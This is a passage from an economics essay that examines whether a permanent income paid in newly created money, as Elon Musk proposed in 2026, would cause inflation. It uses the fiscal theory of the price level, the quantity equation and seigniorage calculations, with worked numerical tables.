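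This result depends heavily on including the debt and its maturity. When Barro and Bianchi used extra spending alone, countries that spent more still had somewhat higher inflation, but the link was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the Economic Policy Institute's finding of no link. Advocates of the fiscal theory can argue that the formula succeeds where a simple demand explanation fails. Skeptics can reply that there are only 21 observations, and that dividing by debt gives a large weight to countries that happened to owe little.

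The formula's prediction for Japan depends on whether the central bank counts as part of the government. Japan's gross debt was 236% of GDP in 2019, so the formula predicts little inflation from even a large payment, and little followed the ¥100,000 grants of 2020. But the Bank of Japan holds over half of that debt and has in effect replaced it with bank reserves, which have no fixed term. Including the central bank would shorten the debt's average maturity and raise the predicted inflation.

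### Doubts about the fiscal explanation

These estimates all make it hard to tell whether the inflation came from unfunded spending or from a mistake by the central bank. Bianchi and his coauthors identify unfunded spending by rising inflation and falling real interest rates, which also occur when a central bank wrongly believes that inflation will pass, as the Fed did in 2021. The real-time forecast is a better test because it did not use data on the inflation it predicted. But Blanchard and others had warned of overheating based on ordinary demand effects, so a correct forecast does not show which explanation is right.

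The model also treats unfunded transfers as long-lasting increases rather than one-time checks. Its estimates from 1960–2007 data imply that half of an unfunded increase would still be in place 38 years later. The inflation in the model therefore comes from people believing that transfers would stay higher for decades without taxes to match. People seem unlikely to have believed this about a $1,400 check, though the assumption fits a permanent income fairly well.

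Barro and Bianchi's results could reflect the effects of recessions, because countries with deeper recessions spent more and a deep recession might itself affect later inflation. They hoped to use COVID-19 deaths to isolate differences in spending that were unrelated to the economy, but deaths were only weakly related to spending. However, they show that their full spending measure, which accounts for debt and its duration, is nearly unrelated to the size of the recession.

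The timing is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If investors had learned in 2020 that governments would inflate away part of the debt, they should have demanded higher interest on long-term bonds at once. Instead, average yields across Barro and Bianchi's sample fell from 2.3% in 2019 to 1.3% in 2020, and were only 1.9% in 2021. They admit that this is hard to explain.

Cochrane dates the loss of faith in repayment to early 2021. Until then, people could regard the deficits as emergency spending that later surpluses would repay, as after a war. Congress then passed the American Rescue Plan, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued that low interest rates made it time to "go big". Congress also suspended its rule that new spending must be offset elsewhere. In 2008, by contrast, the government had at least promised to reduce the debt later. Cochrane adds that inflation eased in the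 summer of 2022, when it became clear that Congress would pass no more multitrillion-dollar packages.

This is plausible, but the period had so much fiscal news that almost any turn in inflation could be matched to some event. Deficits also stayed above 6% of GDP for two years after inflation peaked, even as it fell. That fits the theory if people had already taken those deficits into account, but nobody measured whether they had.

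The oldest objection to the theory is that large deficits have occurred without inflation. The theory has a better answer here, because inflation depends on expected repayment and the interest rate, so a deficit alone proves little. *The Fiscal Roots of Inflation* (Cochrane, 2020) finds that changes in the rate at which people discount future surpluses account for most of the movement in American inflation, more than deficits do. When real interest rates are very low, as in the 2010s, a modest stream of surpluses can support a huge debt.

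The disinflation of the Reagan years, which Sumner treats as proof that a determined Fed can offset deficits, also had fiscal support, though much of it came later. Cochrane points out that most of the measured deficit was interest and the effect of two recessions. By the late 1990s the government was running large primary surpluses. Taxpayers also paid for the disinflation, since investors who had bought ten-year bonds at 15% in 1980 were repaid when inflation was about 3%. The argument's weakness is that investors in 1982 could hardly have foreseen the surpluses of 1998, and the theory depends on what they expected.

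### Permanent payments with no tax behind them

In the small economy described earlier, a basket costs $100 and the government's $10,000 debt is backed by expected surpluses worth 100 baskets. A single unfunded payment of $1,000 caused a one-time price rise of 10%. Suppose the government instead promises one basket a year forever, growing with the economy, and announces that no tax will ever pay for it. If the interest rate is 2 points above the growth rate, that promise has a present value of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 baskets. Only 50 baskets of surpluses are left to back the debt, so the price of a basket doubles to $200.

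The economy makes 100 baskets a year, so this payment is 1% of output. At 2% of output, the promise costs 100 baskets in present value, nothing is left to back the debt, and no price level can balance the government's books. With taxes excluded, the government would have to get real resources every year from people who hold its money while it loses value. A fixed dollar payment would avoid this problem because inflation would reduce its real value, but then the recipients would not have a secure income.

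That sum depends heavily on the interest rate. If AI pushed growth permanently above the interest rate, the promise would cost much less, and this form of the calculation would no longer apply.

A permanent program also couldn't rely on unexpected inflation, which Barro and Bianchi think paid for most of the pandemic spending. Bondholders lose to inflation only if they didn't expect it when they lent. Someone who lends at 4% expecting 2% inflation loses about 3% a year in real terms if inflation turns out to be 7%. Once lenders expect 7%, they ask for 9% and lose nothing. Governments could surprise their creditors in 2021 because they had mostly kept inflation low for a generation, but they can't do so every year with payments written into law.

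Prices would therefore probably respond to the announcement, before any payments were made. Lenders would want higher yields as soon as the law looked likely to pass, and firms would build the expected inflation into contracts. The Treasury constantly has to replace bonds that fall due, so a change in lenders' expectations can spread quickly. Cochrane compares the danger to a bank run, with people selling government debt today because they fear nobody else will buy it next year.

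The closest American precedent for lasting, partly unfunded transfers is probably the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's social programs of the mid-1960s. Bianchi and his coauthors estimate that those transfers explain most of the long rise in inflation that followed, because the Fed accommodated them. They credit Paul Volcker's Fed, backed by Reagan, with ending it. The inflation they attribute to unfunded transfers fell from 3.8 percentage points to 0.8 in the first half of the 1980s. Cochrane doubts part of this story because the deficits of the late 1960s were smaller than later ones that caused no inflation. He gives more weight to slower growth and the breakdown of the system that tied the dollar to gold.

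Congress could stop such a program by repealing it, or attach a tax that would turn it into an ordinary transfer, but taking away an income that people live on is much harder than declining to send a fourth check. The Fed could raise the interest rate on reserves, but with debt at 100% of GDP, two extra points would eventually cost the government 2% of GDP a year, twice as much as the payment in the small economy. If Congress did not cover that interest, the government would have to create more money to pay it. This is the upper right cell of Leeper's table, where neither Congress nor the Fed changes course, and it cannot last. Investors could not end the payments, but they could bring the conflict between Congress and the Fed to a head sooner by refusing to buy new bonds.

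The Fed was in a much easier position in 2022 because the checks had ended before it first raised rates and no law ruled out repaying the debt that funded them.

### American debt and the Fed in late 2026

The federal government now owes the public about $31 trillion, roughly a year's GDP, and net interest took a little over 3% of GDP in fiscal year 2025. A lasting one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add about $300 billion a year to interest costs once the Treasury had replaced its old bonds, about as much as the government spent on the first round of stimulus checks. The increase would come gradually because many of the bonds have years to run, but the Treasury refinances its short-term bills within months.

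Bianchi and his coauthors warned in 2023 that with debt at a record, a small change in the share of it that people expect inflation to cover could cause a large swing in inflation. The economy has less room to absorb such a swing now than it did before the pandemic, because inflation is already well above 2%, mostly due to energy prices, and investors have recently been surprised by inflation once.

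The Fed's conduct so far does not look like fiscal dominance. It raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 even though this added to the Treasury's costs and pushed the Fed into losses. Its purchases of Treasury bills since December 2025 don't seem to help the government, because in Cochrane's terms the Fed is only exchanging one kind of short-term government debt for another.

Political pressure is more worrying. President Trump pressed the Fed throughout 2025 to cut interest rates, partly to reduce the government's interest bill. A central bank under fiscal dominance has to accept that argument. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, wants the Fed to hold fewer bonds, which would be hard to combine with crediting the Treasury's account every month with money it would never get back. But the Fed's independence rests on ordinary legislation, which Congress could change in the same bill that created a permanent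 income paid in new money.

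## Whether AI output would absorb the new money

A permanent income paid in new money would be much less dangerous if the economy produced enough extra goods for the money to buy. Musk predicts that AI and robots will produce so much that the government will have to hand out money to stop prices from falling.

### What Musk has proposed

Before he proposed the checks, Musk guessed on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in late November 2025 that output would outgrow the money supply in "three years or less". He said prices might then fall, interest rates would go to zero and the national debt would be a smaller problem, according to Pringle's *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve* (2025).

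In a post on X on April 17, 2026, Elon Musk called federal checks the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He expected no inflation because AI and robotics would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces the post.

On June 21, Elon Musk wrote that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people" because "we will desperately be fighting deflation", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. He repeated the idea in a July interview described in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, and said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", though he expected money to be irrelevant within ten years.

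Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, found no policy framework or funding mechanism behind Musk's June post. By late September, Musk had still not offered an amount, eligibility rules, a timetable or a bill, according to Barrington's *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (2026).

Musk has not said outright that the Federal Reserve should create the money for the checks. But growth in the money supply matters to his argument only if the checks add to it. Taxing the rich to pay for them would move existing money around.

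An earlier idea for checks would have funded them from government savings. In February 2025 President Trump said he was considering giving Americans 20% of the savings from the cost-cutting drive Musk was then leading. Supporters spoke of up to $5,000 per taxpaying household if the drive saved $2 trillion, but the idea never became law.

Musk has also changed his reason for the payments. In April, he cited unemployment caused by AI. At a White House event in September, he said AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026).

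### The economists' replies

Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses* quotes a reply to the April post on X from Sanjeev Sanyal, formerly the principal economic adviser in India's finance ministry. Sanyal expects AI to disrupt work but also to create new jobs, and he does not believe it will produce more than people have money to buy. He concluded that the plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". That is too strong for a government that pays in its own currency, since it can always create the money. The danger for such a government is inflation, or a growing interest bill on the new reserves.

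Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes the idea that AI will be almost free. He told Business Insider that AI needs "huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital", so replacing everybody would cost companies more than employing them (summarized in TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs*, 2026). This is a good argument against free AI but a weaker one against a large rise in output, because companies will use AI wherever it does a task more cheaply than a person. The cost of a task can also keep falling while the industry's total power use grows.

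The philosopher Karl Widerquist, who has advocated a universal income for decades, also doubts the claim about inflation. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls the prediction possible but "wishful thinking", because a government cannot count on it coming true every year. He expects that governments will at some point have to tax wealthier people to restrain their spending.

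The libertarian magazine Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but opposes the checks because, it says, generous payments lead people to work less. That would also reduce the output that is supposed to absorb the money.

### The quantity equation

Musk's argument is a version of the quantity theory of money, which starts from an equation:

money × velocity = price level × output

Velocity is the number of times a year the average dollar buys part of the economy's output. In early 2020 the United States had about $15.5 trillion in broad money (M2) and annual output of about $22 trillion, so velocity was about 1.4.

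Hanke is one of the theory's best-known defenders. In OMFIF's *US inflation surge is harbinger of what's to come* (2021), he used the equation to argue, correctly, that much more inflation was coming. He and Musk agree on the framework but disagree about how much AI will produce. Musk also uses the framework to explain pandemic-era inflation. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* supports his criticism of the Fed for buying trillions of dollars of government debt.

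In Fortune (2022), Hanke calls the quantity theory "the truth, an identity". The equation is always true because economists calculate velocity by dividing the dollar value of output by the money supply, so it predicts nothing without a forecast of velocity and output.

The table shows what different forecasts imply. M2 grew 5.6% over the year to June 2026, and BNP Paribas expected output to grow 2.6% in 2026, according to Pringle's *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix* (2026). The 10% growth rate for an AI boom and the payment sizes are only illustrations.

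| Case | Money | Velocity | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates of 2026 | +5.6% | no change | +2.6% | +2.9% |
| AI boom, no payments | +5.6% | no change | +10% | −4.0% |
| AI boom, with payments | +15.6% | no change | +10% | +5.1% |
| Payments, no AI boom | +15.6% | no change | +2.6% | +12.7% |
| AI boom, payments, slower spending | +15.6% | −5% | +10% | −0.2% |

The first row is fairly close to the actual rise in consumer prices, which was 3.7% in the year to September 2026. Energy prices explain part of the gap, and consumer prices cover only part of what the economy produces.

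In the second row, Musk's forecast comes true and prices fall. The economist Robert MacCulloch (2025) made this point about an earlier version of Musk's rule, the claim that there is no inflation as long as output grows faster than money. With steady velocity, that rule produces deflation. Prices stay level when money grows as fast as output, which is close to the rule Friedman recommended.

The second and third rows assume the same boom, so whether prices fall or rise depends on the size of the payments. Musk treats "the increase in the money supply" as fixed when he compares it with output, but the checks would be part of that increase. His claim is therefore true only for payments below some limit, and he has never named an amount. He also said on the podcast that the government could not expand the money supply as fast as output. The Fed is technically able to do so, since it creates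 reserves by adding to an account.

The equation also casts doubt on Musk's hope that an AI boom would shrink the national debt. If money grows 5.6% and velocity is steady, the dollar value of output grows 5.6% whether the economy makes 2.6% more goods or 10% more. The debt is in dollars too, so if the extra output only lowered prices, the debt would not shrink relative to GDP. Fortune (2026) makes the related point that deflation increases the real burden of existing debt. New money would help by keeping prices from falling, but only if the payments did not add to the debt.

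### Checks now, output later

Suppose the small economy with 100 baskets and $10,000 starts paying out $500 of new money a year, and AI adds five baskets a year from the beginning. A basket then costs $100 every year. If the extra baskets arrive only from the fourth year, because the country first has to build power plants and robot factories, prices rise for three years and then drift down:

| Year | Money | Baskets | Price of a basket |
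|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| 1 | $10,500 | 100 | $105 |
| 2 | $11,000 | 100 | $110 |
| 3 | $11,500 | 100 | $115 |
| 4 | $12,000 | 105 | $114 |
| 5 | $12,500 | 110 | $114 |
| 6 | $13,000 | 115 | $113 |

Even if Musk is right about the long run, the country would still have three years of about 5% inflation. A central bank could prevent it only by raising interest rates in those years, which would also make the power plants and factories more expensive to finance.

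AI investment itself adds to demand. According to TechSpot, companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and Google recently spent more cash than it took in for the first time since it went public. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, thinks the world will need to spend $5 trillion a year on AI through 2040. BNP Paribas raised its near-term forecasts of American growth in 2026 because of this investment.

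National accounts count a new data center as output in the year it is built. Households can't spend a check on a data center, so if output grows 2.6% and much of that growth is construction, the supply of consumer goods and services grows by less than 2.6%. During construction, builders also compete with other buyers for electricians, transformers and chips. Similarly, in 2021 households wanted more goods than factories and ports could deliver.

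Timing would matter less if the checks went only to people whose work AI had taken over. If a company replaces a clerk with software, the work still gets done, so the clerk's check does not require new output. But Musk wants a universal income, which would also go to people who still had jobs. If it started before AI had raised output much, most of the checks would add to demand without a matching increase in goods.

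Even the clerk's check might add to total demand, because the money the company saves on wages goes to its owners or suppliers, who may spend it. Whether they do is central to the case for Musk's proposal.

### Housing, care and energy

Higher output doesn't hold down every price. Suppose people spend $5,000 a year on things AI can make, such as software and appliances, and $5,000 on housing, buying 50 units of each at $100. AI then doubles the output of software and appliances to 100 units, while housing stays at 50. If the government adds $5,000 of new money and people still split their spending evenly, they spend $7,500 on each. The price of software and appliances falls to $75 a unit, and the price of housing rises to $150.

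| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Price of things that AI can make | $100 | $75 |
| Price of housing | $100 | $150 |
| Average price per unit sold | $100 | $100 |

Money and output have both risen 50% and the average price is the same, as Musk's version of the equation implies, but housing costs 50% more. Somebody who bought the same goods as before would pay 12.5% more, and poorer tenants, who spend most of their income on rent, would face a larger increase. Without the new money, AI goods would have fallen to $50 and housing would have stayed at $100.

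Economist Peter Earle argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that AI may greatly reduce the cost of digital services and standard manufactured goods, but will not make land in Manhattan or Tokyo more abundant. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, similarly replied to Musk's April post that if everyone gets a large check, everyone competes for the same houses, land and schools.

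Earle adds that new money reaches some people before others, which changes relative prices, and that treating inflation as one ratio of money to output is misleading. This is a good reason to look at particular prices, though the average price can still follow the equation, as in the housing example.

So far, it seems plausible that AI output would absorb new money in some sectors. In translation, AI lowered prices and people bought more, according to a study by the journalist Timothy Lee described in Reason magazine. In energy, by contrast, better software could do little about the shock that followed the war in the Middle East, and AI may even raise the price of electricity by using so much of it.

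This objection weakens if robots can build homes, care for the sick and install power plants cheaply. Musk's prediction includes robots as well as software, so he would presumably reply that these things will become cheap too. But robots would reduce only the cost of building, so homes might stay expensive where the main obstacle is the price and zoning of land. Some goods, such as top-floor apartments, would stay scarce even then.

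Earle also notes that investors value AI companies highly because they expect large profits, which would be hard to sustain if nearly all prices collapsed. These valuations are evidence against a world where everything is free, but they are compatible with one in which output is high, wages are low and the profits go to a few owners.

### Faster growth and interest rates

Musk expects deflation to bring interest rates down to zero. Standard economic models point the other way for the neutral interest rate. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, and companies with profitable projects want to borrow more. In the simplest textbook version:

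neutral real rate = people's impatience + growth of income per person

If impatience adds 1% and incomes grow 2% a year, the neutral real interest rate is 3%. If AI raises income growth to 5%, the neutral rate rises to 6%. The interest rate people see is the real rate plus expected inflation, so with a neutral rate of 6% it would reach zero only if people expected prices to fall 6% a year.

The United States went through a milder version of Musk's scenario from 1870 to 1896, when prices fell by about 1.8% a year and the yield on railroad bonds still averaged 4.7%.

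A Brookings study by Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash, which Pringle describes, applies this reasoning to the federal budget. In their estimates, an ordinary productivity boom would cut the annual deficit by over $2 trillion, or almost five percentage points of GDP. AI would probably cut it by less. Greater demand for investment may raise the neutral interest rate, and with it the government's interest bill, and income may move from wages to profits, which the government taxes less. Longer lives and more unemployment would also increase spending. Together these effects would cancel half to two thirds of the reduction, leaving roughly 1.6 to 2.5 points of GDP.

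A higher neutral rate would make money-financed payments more expensive, because the Fed pays interest on the reserves the payments create. If Musk were right about zero interest rates, that cost would disappear. So his interest rate forecast matters for the proposal almost as much as his output forecast.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, is closer to Musk than most central bankers have been. Haver Analytics described his view in August 2026. If productivity rises and pay does not rise as fast, companies' labor cost for each unit of output grows more slowly. Inflation then weakens, and the Fed can cut rates. For example:

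growth in unit labor costs = growth in pay − growth in productivity

With pay rising 4% and productivity 2%, unit labor costs rise 2%. Pringle cites a June 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, that put AI's contribution to labor productivity growth at 1.8% for 2026. If all of that were added to the 2% productivity growth, unit labor costs would rise only 0.2%. But if pay also rose by an extra 1.8%, unit labor costs would still rise 2%, and AI would have made people richer without reducing inflation.

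Warsh's argument about costs and the Brookings study's argument about investment and saving can both be right. Inflation could fall for a while as costs fell, while the neutral rate rose and made a given interest rate looser than it looked. If the Fed cut rates because of AI, it might then stimulate demand too much, particularly if Congress was also sending checks. The Haver Analytics commentary gives another reason for skepticism. Supporters of the administration's policies also expect deregulation to speed up growth, but the deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s did not produce the surge they now predict.

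### How quickly people would spend the money

All but one of the cases in the first table assume constant velocity, but during the pandemic it fell by about a fifth in the year to February 2021, when M2 grew much faster than the dollar value of output. Velocity then recovered as people spent their savings, and prices rose quickly even as M2 stopped growing.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rapid money supply growth does not cause inflation*, written before 2021, describes a longer episode of this kind after the 2008 crisis. Money grew but demand stayed weak, partly because households took years to pay down their debts. The title is too sweeping given the inflation that followed, but the article supports Musk on one point. New money does not raise prices if the people who end up with it hold on to it.

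Expectations also affect velocity. If prices were falling 4% a year, $100 kept in an account would buy about 4% more the next year, without any risk. People would put off purchases and hold more money, so velocity would fall and prices would drop further. New payments could then replace the lost spending without causing inflation. But if people expected the payments to cause inflation, they would spend their money sooner, and velocity would rise.

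Musk's advice would raise the velocity of money. According to TechSpot, he believes people should stop saving for retirement because money won't matter in a decade or two. People who believed him would spend their savings now, years before the robots had produced anything for them to buy.

Velocity would probably be higher with a monthly income than with one-time checks, since people spend a larger share of a regular income than of a windfall. People might also save less because a guaranteed income would ease the fear of losing a job. That fear seems to have led SaverLife users to save more of their checks.

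### When the income goes to people who save it

There is a much better argument for Musk's proposal than the one he gives. If AI replaces workers, income moves from wages to the owners of companies, data centers and land, who are richer and save a larger share of their income. Companies might then be able to produce plenty but find too few customers.

Suppose an economy can produce $100 of output a year. Workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 50%.

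| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $40 |
| Profits and rents | $40 | $60 |
| Workers' spending | $57 | $38 |
| Owners' spending | $20 | $30 |
| Total household spending | $77 | $68 |
| Output left for investment to buy | $23 | $32 |

After the shift, companies have to invest $9 more a year for all output to be sold. Normally interest rates would fall until companies invested that much. If rates reach zero first, companies sell less, lay people off and cut prices, and the layoffs reduce spending further.

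A transfer can close the gap. If the government sends workers $9.50 in new money, they spend about $9 of it and all the output sells at the old prices, so the new money does not cause inflation. A transfer funded by taxing the owners would have to be about twice as large, around $20, because each dollar moved from owners to workers raises spending by only 45 cents. The Miami Herald article similarly describes direct payments as a way to keep money moving after most people lose their paychecks.

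Other evidence fits this. In Galí's model, a money-financed tax cut makes a slump milder when interest rates are stuck at zero, and Japan's universal payment in the 2020 recession caused no noticeable inflation.

The argument that demand will fall short requires that owners save their extra income and that investment doesn't absorb it. In 2026 investment is absorbing a great deal. Google and Musk's own company, Tesla, are both spending more cash than they earn, according to TechSpot. While the building boom lasts, the owners of AI are among the main sources of demand. A shortage of demand would also normally bring low inflation and falling interest rates, but in the fall of 2026 American inflation was well above the Fed's 2% target. Energy accounted for much of the excess.

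Unemployment caused by AI was also small in the 2025 data. Employers attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.1 million announced job cuts that year to AI, according to the Miami Herald article. This count misses jobs that companies never filled. Bourne (2026), who opposes the payments, accepts in *Debatable* that AI is reducing entry-level hiring in some industries, but thinks it is too early to create a large program for a collapse in employment that has not happened.

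The case would become much stronger if the building boom ended after AI had taken over a large share of paid work. Companies would then need less new investment while still earning high profits. The evidence would be a falling neutral rate together with inflation below target. The Brookings study forecasts a rising neutral rate, which is evidence against this outcome, at least while companies are still investing heavily.

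Even then, permanent payments would create a further problem. In the example, workers spend the new $9.50 every year, and the owners save it. After ten years the owners would hold $95 of new money, almost a full year's output if the economy did not grow. Prices would stay stable only while the owners kept holding it. If they spent a quarter of it in one year, demand would jump by more than $23. At a 4% interest rate, the Fed would also be paying nearly $4 a year to keep the money in the banks. Taxing the owners requires a larger transfer but avoids this buildup.

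Falling prices alone would not show that demand was too low. *Good versus Bad Deflation* examines the United States, Britain and Germany in the late nineteenth century, when prices fell slowly while productivity and output grew, and wages bought more each year. In the 1930s, by contrast, prices fell during a depression. If AI lowered prices as in the late nineteenth century, people with jobs would benefit without any new money. People without jobs would still need an income, but that alone would be no reason to pay it in new money.

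The Fed's 2% inflation target leaves some room for such payments. If AI made goods cheaper every year, the Fed would have to ease policy to keep average prices rising by 2%, and the money supply would have to grow faster than it does now. Some of that extra money could go to households as checks, though the Fed could also add it by buying bonds.

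## How much income permanent money creation could pay for

The attorney Ellen Brown (2026) argues in *The AI Revolution* that taxes and borrowing could not realistically pay for a universal high income, so the state would have to issue the money itself, free of debt. The Fed's 2% inflation target leaves room for some new money every year. If the Fed issued it as currency at 2026 growth rates, it would come to between $20 and $40 a month per adult.

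### The limit at steady inflation

Suppose an economy produces $10,000 of output a year and people like to hold currency worth 8% of that, or $800. The next year, real growth and inflation together raise the value of output by 5%, to $10,500, and people want to hold $840. The government can print $40 and spend it, and the notes stay in people's wallets. That $40 is 0.4% of the first year's output.

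If the government prints $100 instead, people have $900, which is $60 more than they want to hold. They try to spend the extra, and prices rise until a year's output is worth $11,250, 8% of which is $900. Prices end up about 7% higher than they would have been.

The same arithmetic works for any country at steady inflation:

new money per year = money people wish to hold × growth of GDP in dollars

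Both amounts of money are measured as shares of GDP, and the result is the yearly seigniorage. The money must pay no interest, which for the Fed means currency.

The United States had $2,483 billion of currency in circulation in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. Federal debt held by the public was then $32.2 trillion, or 100.03% of the fiscal year's GDP, as Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*, report. GDP was therefore about $32.2 trillion and currency about 7.7% of it. If GDP grows 5% a year in dollars, new currency can bring in:

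7.7% × 5% = 0.39% of GDP, or $124 billion a year

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so this is $460 a year for each of them, or $38 a month.

Recent experience suggests that $38 is generous. The dollar value of GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but currency grew only 3% over the year to September. That was $73 billion, enough to pay each adult $23 a month. Demand for notes also varies widely. FRED's *Monetary Authority; Currency in Circulation, Excluding Treasury Currency; Liability, Transactions* (2026) shows $147 billion of new currency in 2021, when interest rates were near zero and holding cash cost almost nothing, and $26 billion in 2024, when rates were high. A payment tied to this growth would have fallen from $45 a month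 to $8 in three years.

The government already earns interest on this money. When people withdraw more notes, the Fed can buy the same amount of bonds, and the interest eventually goes to the Treasury. At 4%, $73 billion of bonds earns $2.9 billion a year. If the Fed gave the $73 billion to households instead, the Treasury would lose that income every year.

### A thousand dollars a month

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. Every three months the government would pay out roughly as much as it did in all three rounds of pandemic checks. Increasing the supply of currency by 5% a year would cover less than 4% of the cost.

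Faster growth raises the limit. Brown quotes Musk's March 2026 prediction that the economy would be ten times its current size in ten years, or about 26% growth a year. The table assumes 2% inflation, a fixed number of adults and currency that stays at 7.7% of GDP.

| Real growth per year | New currency as a share of GDP | Per adult per month, first year | Years until it reaches $1,000 a month at today's prices |
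|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4% | $38 | over 100 |
| 10% | 0.9% | $93 | 25 |
| 20% | 1.7% | $172 | 10 |
| 26% (Musk's prediction) | 2.2% | $218 | 7 |

Permanent money creation could cover $1,000 a month in the first year only if GDP in dollars grew 130% that year. With 2% inflation, output would have to more than double every year.

The last column is more favorable to Musk because the payment grows with the economy. After seven years of the growth he predicts, new currency alone could fund $1,000 a month for every adult at today's prices. But output would be almost five times as large, and the payments would still be only 2.2% of it. Recipients would be better off than they are now but far behind everyone who owned part of the new economy.

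A narrower program fits under the limit more easily. At ordinary growth, the $124 billion would pay $1,000 a month to about 10 million people who had lost their work to AI, or $5,000 a month to about 2 million. That would be significant support if AI displaces workers gradually, but not a universal income.

### Why reserves add little

The Fed had $2,967 billion of reserves outstanding in September 2026, which is more than the currency. The limit on currency does not apply to them, because they pay market interest, but the interest also uses up most of the gain. Over time, what the government can gain from them each year is:

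reserves that banks hold × (growth of GDP in dollars − interest rate on reserves)

Reserves are 9.2% of GDP. If GDP grows 5% a year and the Fed pays 4% interest on reserves, the gain is 0.09% of GDP, or about $30 billion a year, which is $9 a month per adult. If the Fed pays 5%, the gain is zero, and at 6% the reserves cost more than they bring in. Faster growth would not help much if it also pushed up interest rates, as standard models predict for an AI boom.

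Suppose the Fed ignored this and paid for the whole $1,000 a month with reserves, creating still more reserves to cover the interest. With 4% interest and 5% growth, the extra reserves would be worth 96% of GDP after ten years, nearly as much as all the federal debt the public now holds. Interest on them would then be 3.8% of GDP a year, so the program would cost 14% of GDP a year to deliver payments worth a tenth of GDP.

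### The inflation tax

Of the $124 billion a year from new currency, about $50 billion depends on inflation. Someone who keeps $1,000 in notes through a year of 2% inflation can buy about $20 less with them at the end, a loss economists call the inflation tax. To keep the same purchasing power, they have to add $20 in notes, and the government can spend that $20 when it issues the new notes.

A government that needs more revenue can try to raise the inflation tax by printing money faster. But people can avoid the tax by holding less cash, and they try harder as inflation rises. They pay by card, move money into accounts that earn interest, or switch to a foreign currency. Suppose Americans cut their currency holdings relative to GDP by a third for every 10 points of extra inflation, while real growth stays at 3%.

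| Inflation per year | Currency people hold, share of GDP | New currency, share of GDP | Per adult per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.7% | 0.39% | $38 |
| 12% | 5.1% | 0.77% | $77 |
| 22% | 3.4% | 0.86% | $85 |
| 32% | 2.3% | 0.80% | $79 |
| 42% | 1.5% | 0.69% | $68 |

Revenue peaks at around 22% inflation. Inflation at ten times the current target would fund an extra $47 a month for each adult. The one-third figure is only an illustration, and if people reduced their money holdings by less, revenue would peak at a higher inflation rate. If they didn't reduce them at all, inflation of about 124% a year could raise the full tenth of GDP.

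Countries with high inflation tend to hold less money relative to GDP. Voronoi, a data-chart site, puts broad money at 21% of GDP in Argentina and 39% in Turkey, compared with 60–80% in a group of countries that includes the United States. Some of the gap comes from differences in how much people use banks, so it is only a rough sign of how strongly people react to inflation.

The economist Phillip Cagan measured the reaction directly in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation* (1956), a study of seven episodes in which prices rose by more than 50% a month. He assumed that the purchasing power people hold in money shrinks by a constant proportion for each extra point of inflation they expect:

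real money held = constant × e^(−α × expected inflation)

Here α measures how strongly people cut their money holdings as inflation rises. In an economy without growth, steady revenue is the inflation rate times the money held, and it peaks when inflation equals 1 ÷ α. At that point, raising the inflation rate by a hundredth (from 20% to 20.2%, say) makes people cut their holdings by a hundredth, so the government gains no revenue.

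For Germany in 1922 and 1923, Cagan estimated α at about 5.5 with inflation measured per month. Revenue from money creation would therefore have peaked at an inflation rate of 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18% a month, which is about 20% with compounding. Actual inflation averaged 322% a month between August 1922 and November 1923. At its lowest, the whole stock of marks bought about 3% of what it had bought at the start.

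The German government went so far past the peak because people were slow to expect higher inflation. As long as they underestimated the next month's inflation, they held more money than they otherwise would have, and printing still brought in revenue. To keep that up, the government had to print faster every month. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, it also printed most of the money it used to pay the wages of workers who refused to produce for the occupiers.

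Germany had also lost much of its industrial output and owed war reparations, so its history doesn't predict what would happen in the United States. But it does show that a government that had promised people an income could exceed the peak in the table for a while, though inflation would keep accelerating.

### If the state issued all deposits

The calculation changes if the state also creates the money that banks now create. When a bank lends Ben $10,000 for a car, it adds $10,000 to his account, which raises broad money by the same amount. In a sovereign-money system, only the state could create the money people use for payments. Banks would still manage people's accounts, but to lend Ben $10,000 they would first have to raise it from savers willing to give it up for a time.

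The government could then issue enough new money each year to match the growth in deposits as well as notes. Based on the Fed's figures for September 2026, that amount could vary widely, depending on which deposits the state takes over.

| The state issues | Amount | Share of GDP | Per adult per month at 5% growth | Growth in dollar GDP that would pay $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency only | $2.5 trillion | 8% | $38 | 130% |
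| Also demand deposits, mostly checking accounts | $9.7 trillion | 30% | $150 | 33% |
| Also savings and other accounts open to withdrawal | $20.1 trillion | 63% | $311 | 16% |

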